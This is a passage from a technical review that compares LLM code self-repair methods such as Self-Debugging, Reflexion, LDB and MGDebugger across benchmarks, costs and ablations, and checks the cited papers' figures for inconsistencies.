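| StarCoder | MBPP | 51.6 | 54.4 | 54.8 | 55.4 | 3 of 500 |

LDB comes first in all nine rows, though none of its leads is large and three are one problem each. If the three versions were equally good and the rows independent, LDB would come first in every row about once in 20,000 tries. The rows share problems and code, so the real odds are less extreme, but chance is still a poor explanation. LDB was better in this setup by about one problem in a hundred.

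LDB's small lead could also come from a weak reimplementation of Self-Debugging. With GPT-3.5, the reimplementation looks faithful. It raised MBPP accuracy from 67.6% to 74.4%, while Chen and colleagues had gone from 67.6% to 74.2% with explanation. On TransCoder, both versions gained 3.6 points. With StarCoder on MBPP, the reimplementation gained 2.8 points, against 5.0 in the original. However, 20 of the 33 problems in LDB's lead come from GPT-3.5, where the reimplementation closely matches the original.

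The gap was wider on the 14 programs that Reflexion had left wrong. With GPT-3.5 as the debugger, Self-Debugging fixed one and LDB fixed six. GPT-4's seed programs started at 87.2% accuracy in this comparison, and Self-Debugging fixed two of the 21 wrong ones while LDB fixed four.

Zhong and colleagues also plotted accuracy after each round for GPT-3.5 on HumanEval. Self-Debugging and resampling both level off after two or three rounds. LDB climbs a little more slowly at first but is still improving at the tenth, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the new information from each run. LDB's lead therefore depends on the limit of ten rounds, and would probably be smaller or gone at two or three.

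### LDB behind a bare "this is wrong"

Shi and colleagues used three newer open models and kept the LDB study's ten rounds and visible tests. They added a baseline, here called the bare message, that tells the model only that its code is incorrect and asks for a fix. The HumanEvalFix rows give the share of planted bugs each method repaired, so they have no seed score.

| Model | Benchmark | Seed program | Bare message | Reflexion | Self-Debugging, explanation | Self-Debugging, dry run | LDB |
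|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | HumanEval | 76.8 | 82.3 | 90.9 | 87.2 | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | MBPP | 67.2 | 69.4 | 76.6 | 73.4 | 72.6 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | HumanEvalFix | – | 85.4 | 91.5 | 74.4 | 79.3 | 81.1 |
| CodeQwen1.5 | HumanEval | 76.2 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 84.8 | 79.3 |
| CodeQwen1.5 | MBPP | 67.4 | 74.0 | 78.6 | 77.4 | 76.8 | 72.8 |
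| CodeQwen1.5 | HumanEvalFix | – | 82.9 | 81.7 | 78.7 | 73.2 | 56.7 |
| Codestral | HumanEval | 75.6 | 88.4 | 86.6 | 89.6 | 84.1 | 83.5 |
| Codestral | MBPP | 65.4 | 71.6 | 75.2 | 76.4 | 73.6 | 72.2 |
| Codestral | HumanEvalFix | – | 79.3 | 78.0 | 86.6 | 72.6 | 78.1 |

The three models together wrote 117 wrong programs on HumanEval. Reflexion fixed 60, Self-Debugging with explanation 59, the bare message 45, the dry run 43 and LDB 30. The gap between the bare message and LDB was clearest for CodeQwen1.5, where the bare message fixed 15 of 39 wrong programs and LDB fixed only five. Differences this large are much harder to attribute to chance than those in the LDB paper.

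LDB did better in other tests. On MBPP it fixed 95 of the 500 wrong programs, more than the bare message (75) but fewer than Self-Debugging with explanation (136) and Reflexion (152). With DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, LDB beat both versions of Self-Debugging on MBPP and HumanEvalFix.

On HumanEvalFix, the bare message repaired 406 of 492 planted bugs, close to Reflexion's 412 and more than Self-Debugging with explanation (393), the dry run (369) or LDB (354). The planted bugs are small changes to correct solutions, so a model may find them by rereading the code, without help from the failed test.

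For stronger models Shi and colleagues kept only the baselines they considered most competitive, which left LDB out.

| Model | Benchmark | Seed program | Self-Debugging, explanation | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | 90.2 | 93.3 | 94.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HumanEval | 89.6 | 93.3 | 93.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | HumanEval | 79.3 | 86.6 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o | LiveCodeBench | 29.0 | 32.8 | 33.6 |

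Reflexion leads here by two, one, five and one problems. The LiveCodeBench row covers 131 problems from February to May 2025, which are too recent for GPT-4o to have trained on. Both methods left about two thirds of them unsolved.

These tests may not have used Reflexion in its original form. The original method writes its own tests, and those caused many of its false passes on MBPP. Shi and colleagues describe Reflexion as reflecting on execution results with a memory buffer, and they take the visible tests from the task descriptions. If their version of Reflexion used those supplied tests instead of writing its own, it avoided the method's main weakness, which would be consistent with its strong MBPP scores.

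### Re-runs by other groups

Three further papers used at least two of the methods as baselines. Each proposes its own method, so its case doesn't depend on how Self-Debugging, Reflexion and LDB rank against each other.

*Planning-Driven Programming* (2024), which introduces a method that writes and checks a plan before coding, compared Self-Debugging with explanation against LDB. Each method had up to 12 rounds. The scores are averages of three runs. The "ET" benchmarks add about 100 hidden tests per problem. Each cell gives Self-Debugging first and LDB second.

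| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval-ET | MBPP | MBPP-ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81.1 / 82.9 | 72.0 / 72.6 | 71.2 / 72.4 | 56.0 / 55.6 |
| Llama-3 70B | 81.7 / 84.1 | 68.3 / 72.0 | 63.6 / 57.2 | 50.0 / 44.8 |
| Phi-3 14B | 51.2 / 65.9 | 45.7 / 54.9 | 45.8 / 52.4 | 36.6 / 42.8 |

With GPT-3.5, the HumanEval scores match those of Zhong and colleagues to the decimal, but the added hidden tests cut LDB's lead from three problems to one. On MBPP, LDB goes from six problems ahead to two behind. Some of the extra programs that LDB "fixed" were therefore wrong in ways the original tests missed. The standard deviation between runs reaches 1.0 point for GPT-3.5, so LDB's original HumanEval lead of 1.8 points is weak evidence in any case.

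With the other two models, the differences were large and went in both directions. LDB solved 24 more HumanEval problems than Self-Debugging with Phi-3, and Self-Debugging solved 32 more MBPP problems than LDB with Llama-3. Giving GPT-3.5 all three original MBPP tests instead of one raised Self-Debugging's score by 3.2 points and LDB's by 2.0.

In *NL-Debugging*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran all three methods on harder problems, 300 from APPS and 300 from the contest site Codeforces. Every method started from the same seed programs and had five rounds. The table sums their results across difficulty levels to give the number of problems solved out of 600.

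| Model | Seed program | Reflexion | Self-Debugging, explanation | Self-Debugging, dry run | LDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 159 | 204 | 234 | 226 | 209 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 220 | 323 | 331 | 331 | 322 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 118 | 132 | 151 | 141 | 135 |

Self-Debugging solves the most problems with every model, and Reflexion and LDB are within five problems of each other. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all the methods are within nine problems of each other, so the choice of method hardly mattered there. Every method solves over 100 more problems than the seed programs.

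Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *InspectCoder*, tested Self-Debugging and LDB using the published code and prompts, with at most five rounds. They collected wrong programs written by Qwen2.5-Max, 607 from BigCodeBench and 151 from LiveCodeBench, and left out those that failed only on hidden tests. The table gives the percentage repaired.

| Wrong programs from | Repairing model | Self-Debugging, explanation | Self-Debugging, dry run | LDB |
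|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Max | 57.0 | 58.3 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Max | 5.3 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | DeepSeek-V3 | 6.6 | 10.7 | 17.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o | 3.3 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.3 | 8.6 | 17.2 |

LDB is ahead in four of the five rows. On BigCodeBench it repaired 38 more programs than the dry run, its largest lead in any of these studies. All the BigCodeBench tests are visible, so there are no hidden tests to identify programs that pass the visible ones but are still wrong. The last three rows do not measure self-repair, because those models were fixing code that Qwen2.5-Max had written.

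The bare message repaired only 53 of the 607 BigCodeBench programs, while Self-Debugging with explanation repaired 346. BigCodeBench tasks call many library functions, and a model that doesn't see the error message has to guess which call went wrong. Adnan and Kuhn found that real variable values helped most on BigCodeBench, so how much LDB helps seems to depend on the kind of task.

### What could explain the reversal

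*Planning-Driven Programming* comes closest to isolating the effect of the model, because it changed the model and kept the tests, round limit and seed prompts fixed. The ranking of the methods changed with the model, but LDB did far better relative to the other methods with the newer Phi-3 than with GPT-3.5. Newer models alone therefore do not explain the differences in ranking.

Two models also gave different results in two studies, so something besides the model must differ between the studies. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired twice as many contest programs with LDB as with a dry run, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiments it solved nine fewer problems with LDB. With DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, Reflexion was the best of the three methods on HumanEval and the worst on the contest problems.

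The prompts are a plausible explanation, but no experiment swaps one group's prompts for another's while keeping everything else the same. LDB requires the model to return a small data record for every block, and a model that breaks the format may lose the feedback. In *Planning-Driven Programming*, a method called MapCoder failed completely with Phi-3 because it needs strictly formatted XML replies. LDB worked well with Phi-3, so at least one small model can handle its format.

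Sampling temperature could also affect the results. Zhong and colleagues set it to zero for LDB's verdicts, while Shi and colleagues used 0.8 for MGDebugger and did not specify a value for the baselines. A model that returns its old program unchanged at temperature zero is likely to keep returning it, whereas at 0.8 the replies vary, so each round is a fresh attempt. This may be why the bare message did so well over ten rounds.

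No study varied the temperature alone. Zhang and colleagues ran every method at temperature zero, and Self-Debugging still solved more problems than LDB with all three models. The reversal can therefore occur without a difference in temperature, although such a difference may have widened the gap in the MGDebugger paper.

Shi and colleagues suspect that the detail in long traces distracts the model. Their table allows a check, because they also ran LDB by line and by function. The function version has almost no trace, so it should do much better than the block version if distraction is the problem.

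| HumanEval accuracy | LDB, function | LDB, block | LDB, line | Bare message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 81.7 | 84.1 | 82.3 | 82.3 |
| CodeQwen1.5 | 80.5 | 79.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 |
| Codestral | 82.3 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 88.4 |

It gained two problems with CodeQwen1.5 and lost four and two with the other two models. Even without a trace, LDB stayed eight problems behind the bare message with CodeQwen1.5 and ten behind with Codestral. The main cause of that shortfall must therefore be something all three versions share, such as the request for verdicts, the reply format or the way Shi and colleagues ran the code, rather than the trace.

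They offer another experiment as evidence of noise. MGDebugger has the model simulate each run, and they replaced the simulation with real traces collected by LDB's method. HumanEval accuracy fell by three problems, but the repair success rate in the same row implies a drop of 11. The two figures can't both be right, since the accuracy implies a repair success rate of 68.4% and the table gives 47.4%. On MBPP, where the two figures agree, accuracy fell by five problems out of 500.

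Wang and colleagues found the opposite with InspectCoder, which lets the model pause a running program in a debugger and print the variables it chooses. When a language model imitated the debugger, so that the values were no longer real, the number of repaired BigCodeBench programs fell from 412 to 357. In InspectCoder the model prints one value at a time, whereas the traces in the MGDebugger experiment contain everything. Real values may help when the model selects them and distract it when it receives them all at once, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to settle this.

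### Calls, time and money per round

A round of Reflexion, Self-Debugging or LDB takes two calls to the model when the feedback and the new program come in separate replies. Reflexion makes one more call at the start to write its tests. The bare message and resampling take one call per round.

| Method | Calls before the first repair | Calls in each round | Total after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
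| Reflexion | 2 (tests, seed program) | 2 (reflection, new program) | 22 |
| Self-Debugging | 1 (seed program) | 2 (explanation or dry run, new program) | 21 |
| LDB | 1 (seed program) | 2 (verdicts, new program) | 21 |
| Bare message | 1 (seed program) | 1 (new program) | 11 |
| Resampling | 1 (seed program) | 1 (new program) | 11 |

In Zhong and colleagues' ten-round curve, LDB had almost twice as many model calls as resampling. The calls also differ in size. LDB's feedback prompt contains a trace of up to ten blocks, while a Self-Debugging prompt contains only the program and the failed test. Reflexion has to write its tests even for a problem that the seed program already solves.

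LDB hardly takes longer per round. Zhong and colleagues timed both methods with GPT-3.5 on HumanEval and got 17.23 seconds for LDB and 17.08 for Self-Debugging. Nearly all of it is waiting for the model:

| Stage | LDB | Self-Debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Run the program | 0.01 s | 0.01 s |
| Record the trace | 0.09 s | – |
| Write the feedback | 9.25 s | 9.84 s |
| Write the new program | 7.83 s | 7.17 s |

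LDB needed 6.2 rounds on average, or about 107 seconds per program. Self-Debugging got almost all of its improvement in the first three rounds (51 seconds). Stopping after three rounds therefore loses little with Self-Debugging but gives up part of LDB's advantage.

Later repair rounds help strong models little. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) measured what share of the remaining problems each repair attempt solved. GPT-4's gains were negligible by the third attempt, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was still improving at the fifth. *Enhancing LLM Code Generation* (2025), which combined LDB with a team of model agents, lowered LDB's limit of ten rounds to reduce computation. In *Planning-Driven Programming*, seed programs made up only about 2% of LDB's tokens with GPT-4o. LDB and resampling both improved little after roughly 6,300 tokens per problem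 on APPS and 2,000 on CodeContests, another set of contest problems.

Wang and colleagues measured time and money on the 607 BigCodeBench programs with Qwen2.5-Max.

| Method | Programs repaired | Time per program | Cost per program | Repairs per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Debugging, explanation | 346 | 209 s | $0.0179 | 31.8 |
| Self-Debugging, dry run | 354 | 202 s | $0.0198 | 29.5 |
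| LDB | 392 | 194 s | $0.0227 | 28.5 |

LDB cost 27% more than explanation and repaired 13% more programs. Each of the 46 additional repairs cost about 6 cents, twice the average cost of a repair with explanation. LDB was slightly faster per program, probably because it finished in fewer rounds.

On the LiveCodeBench programs, LDB's cost doubled to $0.0446 per program, and it made 1.8 repairs per dollar against about three for Self-Debugging. That comparison is doubtful because the two costs reported for Self-Debugging, $0.0179 and $0.0198, are the same on both benchmarks, although it took more than one and a half times as long on LiveCodeBench. One pair of figures is probably a copying error.

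## Repairing a function as one unit or in parts (2024–2025)

MGDebugger beat Reflexion, Self-Debugging and LDB on every benchmark where Shi and colleagues compared them. The researchers attribute this to MGDebugger splitting a function into smaller ones and repairing each separately. They think the older methods struggle with complex code because those methods treat the function as a single unit.

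### The argument

When a model repairs a whole function in one prompt, it must find every fault at once, and in a long function it can lose track of details. It also rewrites the lines that were already correct, so a fix in one place can break another.

Zhong and colleagues objected that Self-Debugging and similar methods treat a program as indivisible, and Shi and colleagues later made the same objection to LDB. The objection to LDB is only half right, because LDB inspects the code block by block. But it collects all the verdicts in one reply and then has the model rewrite the entire function, so a correct block is as exposed to new mistakes as it is in Self-Debugging.

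A small calculation shows when splitting should pay off. Suppose a function has $m$ parts, of which $b$ are faulty. A rewrite fixes each faulty part with probability $p$ and leaves each correct part intact with probability $s$. If every try starts from the same faulty program, the expected number of rewrites is

$$\text{whole function: } \frac{1}{p^{\,b}\, s^{\,m-b}} \qquad\qquad \text{in parts: } \frac{b}{p}$$

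The first grows exponentially with the number of faults and the second only in proportion to it. With the invented values $p = 0.7$ and $s = 0.95$:

| Function | Rewrites, whole function | Rewrites, in parts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 parts, 1 faulty | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 5 parts, 2 faulty | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 15 parts, 6 faulty | 13.5 | 8.6 |

Splitting therefore makes little difference to a short function with one bug and a large difference to a long one with several. The calculation favours splitting by assuming that the model knows which parts are faulty. Knowing this requires a correct test for each part, but benchmarks supply tests only for the whole function.

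### How MGDebugger works

1. **Split.** The model rewrites the failed program as a tree of functions, with the main function at the root and the functions it calls below. Each subfunction should be the smallest reusable piece of code with a purpose of its own.
2. **Derive tests.** For each function in the tree, the model reads the whole program and the visible tests. It works out what input the function would receive during each test and what it ought to return.
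3. **Run.** The program runs the function on these derived tests. If the function passes, the model leaves it alone.
4. **Simulate and repair.** If a test fails, the model acts as a Python interpreter. It steps through the function, tracks the important variables, says where the run goes wrong and writes a corrected version.
5. **Move up.** The procedure starts at the leaves of the tree and reaches a function only after it has dealt with everything that function calls. The main function comes last.

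One full pass over the tree counts as one round, and MGDebugger gets up to ten.

Step 4 is a dry run, the technique that LDB replaced with real variable values. Shi and colleagues prefer the dry run because a real trace of a higher-level function also records the execution of its subfunctions, which the method has already checked. Splitting should also make the simulation more reliable. At 98% accuracy per step, the chance of an error-free run rises from 36% for 50 steps to 82% for 10.

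Step 2 is the weak point because the model writes the derived tests itself, and a wrong test can make it "repair" a correct subfunction. The published algorithm puts a repaired subfunction back into the tree without rerunning its own tests. A bad repair is detected only if it makes a function higher up fail, or in the next round.

### A repair that adds a bug

Shi and colleagues illustrate their argument with a problem from HumanEvalFix about the Collatz sequence. The sequence starts from a positive integer, halves each even number, and triples each odd number and adds one, until it reaches 1. From 5 it runs 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The function must return the odd numbers in the sequence in ascending order, so the answer for 5 is `[1, 5]`. This is a compact version of the faulty program:

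```python
def get_odd_collatz(n):
    odds = [n] if n % 2 == 1 else []
    while n > 1:
        n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else n * 2 + 1
        if n % 2 == 1:
            odds.append(n)
    return sorted(odds)
```

The planted bug is `n * 2 + 1`, which should be `n * 3 + 1`. The whole-function methods found and corrected it, but they also moved the line that stores odd numbers ahead of the line that updates `n`:

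```python
    odds = []
    while n > 1:
        if n % 2 == 1:
            odds.append(n)
        n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else n * 3 + 1
    return sorted(odds)
```

The loop now stops when `n` reaches 1, before the program stores that 1, so the answer for 5 is `[5]`. Shi and colleagues suspect that having to pick out odd numbers distracted the model while it corrected the sequence.

MGDebugger splits those two jobs into one subfunction that generates the sequence and another that keeps the odd numbers. For the input 5, the derived test for the first would expect `[5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1]`, and the test for the second would check that this list is reduced to `[5, 1]`. Only the first subfunction fails its test, so the model corrects the multiplier there and doesn't need to change the second.

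The example also favours simulation over a real trace. Doubling a number and adding one always gives an odd number, so from 5 the faulty program goes to 11, 23, 47 and so on, and a real run never finishes. A model simulating the program can stop at 11, where the sequence should have 16.

This example is weaker evidence for the general claim because the function is seven lines long and the original bug was a single character. The new bug is also easy to detect, since the task description gives `[1, 5]` as the answer for 5. A repair loop with that case as a visible test would reject the rewritten program and try again. It would lose one round, and the repair would fail only if the model kept making the same mistake.

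### Scores

The table compares MGDebugger's accuracy, in per cent, with that of the best other method for the same model and benchmark. For HumanEvalFix, the figures are the share of planted bugs repaired.

| Model | Benchmark | Best other method | MGDebugger | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | HumanEval | 90.9 (Reflexion) | 94.5 | 6 of 164 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | MBPP | 76.6 (Reflexion) | 80.0 | 17 of 500 |
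| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | HumanEvalFix | 91.5 (Reflexion) | 97.6 | 10 of 164 |
| CodeQwen1.5 | HumanEval | 87.8 (Reflexion, Self-Debugging) | 91.5 | 6 of 164 |
| CodeQwen1.5 | MBPP | 78.6 (Reflexion) | 80.8 | 11 of 500 |
| CodeQwen1.5 | HumanEvalFix | 82.9 (bare message) | 87.8 | 8 of 164 |
| Codestral | HumanEval | 89.6 (Self-Debugging) | 94.5 | 8 of 164 |
| Codestral | MBPP | 76.4 (Self-Debugging) | 76.8 | 2 of 500 |
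| Codestral | HumanEvalFix | 86.6 (Self-Debugging) | 90.2 | 6 of 164 |

MGDebugger leads in all nine rows, and Shi and colleagues report that the improvements are statistically significant over ten repetitions. The leads are larger than those LDB had over Self-Debugging in the LDB paper. They shrink with stronger models. With both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MGDebugger solves three more HumanEval problems than Reflexion. In an online discussion of the paper, Shi and colleagues later reported that MGDebugger scored 100% on HumanEval with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and suggested that the benchmark might need to be retired. They gave no score for DeepSeek-R1 on its own, so the gain from MGDebugger is unknown.

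HumanEvalFix sorts its bugs into six types. Shi and colleagues report that MGDebugger has a strong advantage on two of them, missing logic and excess logic, which they regard as low-level faults that whole-function methods overlook. Their results only partly support this. On the 25 bugs with missing logic, MGDebugger ties for first when run with two of the three models and leads by one bug with the third. On the 31 bugs with excess logic, it leads by three with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and by one with Codestral, but trails Self-Debugging by one with CodeQwen1.5.

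### Removing the hierarchy

Shi and colleagues tested which parts of MGDebugger matter by removing them one at a time, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite as the model. Of the seed programs, 38 were wrong on HumanEval and 164 on MBPP. The counts of fixed programs below are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Version | HumanEval accuracy | Fixed, of 38 | Printed repair success rate | MBPP accuracy | Fixed, of 164 |
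|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.5% | 29 | 76.3% | 80.0% | 64 |
| No hierarchy | 89.0% | 20 | 52.6% | 78.2% | 55 |
| No simulated run | 90.2% | 22 | 61.3% | 79.2% | 60 |
| No derived tests | 90.9% | 23 | 60.5% | 79.2% | 60 |
| Real traces instead of simulation | 92.7% | 26 | 47.4% | 79.0% | 59 |

Removing the hierarchy lowers the repair success rate on HumanEval from 76.3% to 52.6%. This is the best evidence for the argument, because the rest of the method stays the same. The reduced version repairs nine fewer programs on each benchmark. If the full method solved everything the reduced version solved and nine more, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about once in 256 tries. The evidence is weaker if each version solved some problems that the other missed, and the totals don't show whether that happened.

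MGDebugger fixes seven fewer HumanEval programs without the simulated run and six fewer without the derived tests, so the hierarchy matters most, but not by a wide margin. Without the hierarchy, it still fixes 55 MBPP programs, eight more than Reflexion, so about half of its lead on that benchmark comes from something other than splitting the function.

Two of the reported repair rates on HumanEval can't be right. The 47.4% for real traces contradicts the accuracy in the same row. The 61.3% without the simulated run doesn't correspond to any whole number of programs out of 38, and the accuracy implies 57.9%. Shi and colleagues base part of their case against real traces on the drop to 47.4%, but the accuracies show only a small disadvantage.

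The ablation also doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the function. In step 1 the model rewrites the faulty program and may fix or introduce a mistake. Removing the hierarchy removes this rewrite and several calls to the model. The calculation above predicts almost no benefit from splitting a short function with one fault, so a loss of nine programs on functions this small suggests that the rewrite and the extra calls account for some of the hierarchy's benefit.

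Shi and colleagues also read through programs that MGDebugger had fixed on HumanEval and sorted them by type of bug. Of 23 programs, 13 had low-level bugs, such as wrong operators or variable names, and 10 had high-level ones, such as a faulty algorithm or a misread task. They take this to confirm that the method handles bugs at several levels. But the accuracy implies 29 fixed programs, not 23, and they didn't sort any other method's fixes for comparison, so Reflexion or Self-Debugging might show the same mixture.

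### Results by code length

If the argument is right, MGDebugger's advantage should grow as functions get longer. Shi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's programs into three equal groups by length and compared repair success rates with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. Most methods did worse on longer code. MGDebugger stayed ahead at every length, and its lead was largest on the longer programs of HumanEval and HumanEvalFix. Shi and colleagues don't claim the same pattern for MBPP.

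The argument predicts this result, but the range of lengths is narrow. Even the longest third of HumanEval consists of single functions that fit easily in a prompt, not the long, multi-part code the argument is about. The HumanEval groups are also small, because only 38 wrong programs were available for repair. If they divide evenly, each group has around 13, and one more fix raises its repair success rate by about eight points. HumanEvalFix is the better test, with about 55 programs in each group, although each program has only one planted bug.

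LiveCodeBench's contest problems require whole programs, which is closer to the case MGDebugger is meant for. GPT-4o solved 48 of 131 problems with MGDebugger and 44 with Reflexion, a difference small enough to be due to chance. MGDebugger fixed only 10 of the 93 programs that were initially wrong. Adnan and Kuhn suspect that contest programs often fail because the whole approach is wrong. If so, splitting such a program into a tree of functions would leave the wrong approach in place.

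### What a round costs

Every method had ten rounds, but a round of MGDebugger takes more than the two calls that Self-Debugging and LDB need. If the tree has $m$ functions and $d$ of them fail their tests, MGDebugger needs about

$$m + d$$

calls, because it writes tests for every function and repairs those that fail. For the Collatz program, with three functions and one fault, that is four calls. Ten such rounds take 40 calls, plus one to split the program, against 20 for Self-Debugging. The prompts are not short either. Every request for tests contains the full program, so the model reads it once per function.

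The MGDebugger paper doesn't report token counts. In the online discussion, one of its authors wrote that methods such as Self-Debugging, LDB and Reflexion often use more than five debugging tokens for each token of finished code, and that MGDebugger's overhead might be "slightly higher". The author gave no measurement, and the difference is probably larger, judging by the number of calls.

The extra calls matter because repeated attempts alone help a lot in this setup, where telling the model only that its code was wrong often did better than LDB. One result suggests that MGDebugger's lead doesn't come only from having more attempts. On HumanEvalFix, it had repaired over 95% of the bugs after five rounds, while Reflexion had repaired 91.5% after ten. The two used about the same number of calls if a typical program splits into three functions with one at fault. Shi and colleagues didn't report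 how many functions their programs split into, so this is only a rough check. A comparison at equal tokens, like the one Olausson and colleagues made for repair and resampling, would settle the question.

### Human-written bugs in Java

Shi and colleagues also tested MGDebugger on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects. The functions come from working software, but people wrote them, so fixing them is not self-repair. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and allowed up to 200 proposed fixes per bug. Three engineers checked by hand whether fixes that passed the tests were equivalent to the developers' own.

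| Method | Fixed, of 255 bugs (version 1.2) | Fixed, of 82 bugs (version 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatRepair | 114 | 48 |
| Mulpor | 92 | 59 |
| MGDebugger | 129 | 64 |

MGDebugger fixed the most bugs in both sets. Its total for version 1.2 may be a misprint, because the counts for the six projects add up to 134.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the method carries over to production code with complex structure, but their choice of bugs made the test easier than this conclusion suggests. Every bug in the first set lies within one function, every bug in the second lies within one line, and the methods were given the exact location. The model therefore didn't have to search for faults, although half of the argument for the method is that a model loses track of them when it has to search a long function.

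Five of the methods fixed the same 36 bugs. MGDebugger fixed 25 bugs that no other method did, and Mulpor, despite a lower total, fixed 26 such bugs. Repair in parts therefore fixes bugs that the other methods miss, but it does not replace those methods.

### Evidence from later work

Few tests use long programs with several interacting functions. Liu, Liu and colleagues note in *RepoDebug* that debugging datasets mostly measure repair of single functions and neglect whole repositories. Wang and colleagues limited InspectCoder to generated functions because they regard repository work as a separate challenge, in which the model must explore the code and infer requirements from a bug report. On short functions, repairing the program as one unit is not a great disadvantage. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* reports that plain repair prompts now help models with as few as 8 billion parameters,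 without special training.

*DebugRepair* (2026) arranges the repair attempts, rather than the code, in a hierarchy. In each debugging session, the model first attempts a direct fix from the faulty function and the failure. If that fails, it tries again over further rounds with debugging information. Once a fix passes the tests, the method prompts the model for variants with similar logic but different implementations, since a fix that passes may still be wrong. The method divides the attempts into sessions to keep the model from getting stuck on one poor line of repair.

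Other systems divide the work of debugging but keep the code in one piece. *UniDebugger* (Lee et al., 2025) coordinates several model agents at three levels, so that the effort can adapt to the difficulty of the bug. It fixed 1.25 to 2.56 times as many Defects4J bugs as the methods it was compared with, even though only those methods were told which statements were faulty. This is good evidence that a model can find faults in real code when the search is organised well, but it provides little evidence on whether a small function is easier to repair than a large one.

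*TraceCoder* (2026) aims to limit the damage done by rewriting by stopping the model from changing code unrelated to the bug. One agent writes a step-by-step plan for changing the code, and a second agent carries it out. The second agent may correct small omissions, such as a variable name or a boundary condition, as long as it doesn't contradict the plan. MGDebugger prevents unrelated changes by repairing each subfunction separately.

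Gulati's *Execution Trace–Guided LLM Debugging*, a Stanford student project, comes closest to comparing the two approaches directly. It tested debugging in a single prompt, splitting the code into chunks, and three other approaches, scoring each on how accurately it identified bugs, how small its changes were compared with a reference solution, and its cost. Models tended to change more than the bug required, which supports Shi and colleagues' complaint about whole-function rewriting. No approach was best on every measure, and those that fixed more bugs gave less control over what else the model changed.

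## Repair guided by tests the model writes itself (2025)

Self-Debugging and LDB work best when given correct tests, but a programmer often has only a description of what the code should do. Reflexion was designed for that case and has the model write its own tests. Whether its published scores show that this works depends partly on which tests the repair loop used, which is disputed.

### Which tests each method sees

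| Method | Tests that guide repair | Tests that score the result |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, as published | Up to six self-written tests | The benchmark's tests |
| Self-Debugging on MBPP | The first of the three tests | All three |
| Self-Debugging on TransCoder | All ten tests | The same ten |
| LDB on HumanEval | Examples in the task description | The benchmark's tests |

Shinn and colleagues object that Self-Debugging repairs code against the benchmark's own tests. The objection is fair for TransCoder but weaker for MBPP, where a repaired program must still pass two tests the model has not seen.

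Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) made a similar criticism of Reflexion in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*. They wrote that Reflexion takes its feedback from self-written tests but "triggers the repair using hidden oracle tests". An oracle test is one whose expected output is known to be correct.

Checking each version against the hidden tests would inflate the score. The model would keep a correct program that failed a wrong self-written test, and it would get another try when a wrong program passed its self-written tests. Every new version would also get its own chance at the hidden tests, so the score would be closer to pass@k than to pass@1.

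The Reflexion paper describes a different loop, in which a false pass on the self-written tests ends the run. Shinn and colleagues attribute Reflexion's below-baseline score on MBPP to such false passes. A hidden check would have left every correct seed program alone, so Reflexion could then have scored below the baseline only if the two runs started from different seed programs. It would also have stopped the model from breaking correct programs in the experiment without self-written tests, where the model edited them in every round.

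The public code adds little evidence. The README of an earlier version points to separate scripts that score finished runs with the benchmarks' tests, which fits the paper's account but doesn't rule out a second check inside the loop. Shinn described an early HumanEval version of the code as "a relaxation on the internal success criteria" of the original paper, but didn't explain in that note what the relaxation was.

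Chen, Tao and colleagues cite no code or experiment to support their charge. The published MBPP results are evidence against it, but the HumanEval results, where Reflexion's score rose, can't rule out a hidden check.

### How often the self-written tests are right

To measure repair without any such help, Chen, Tao and colleagues evaluated GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. They used 164 problems from HumanEval+, 378 from MBPP+ (a version of MBPP with 35 times as many tests) and 450 from LiveCodeBench that were published between September 2023 and September 2024. Each model wrote a seed program and ten tests from the problem description, then had up to two rounds of repair. The temperature was zero throughout.

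The researchers checked each test's input with assertions about valid arguments, and checked its expected output by running the reference solution from HumanEval or MBPP. A suite counts as correct only if all its expected outputs are right.

| Model | HumanEval: inputs | Outputs | Whole suites | MBPP: inputs | Outputs | Whole suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 89.8% | 59.1% | 94.8% | 85.6% | 58.7% |
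| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.7% | 89.1% | 56.7% | 95.8% | 87.4% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.5% | 84.7% | 49.4% | 90.8% | 82.1% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 97.2% | 84.8% | 44.5% | 94.3% | 77.3% | 44.4% |

The models rarely chose an invalid input, but they often got the expected output wrong. On HumanEval, 89.8% of GPT-4o's expected outputs were right, and about 60% of its test suites had no mistakes. If the mistakes were independent, only 0.898¹⁰ = 34% of the suites would have none, so the mistakes must cluster in certain problems, probably those the model misunderstood.

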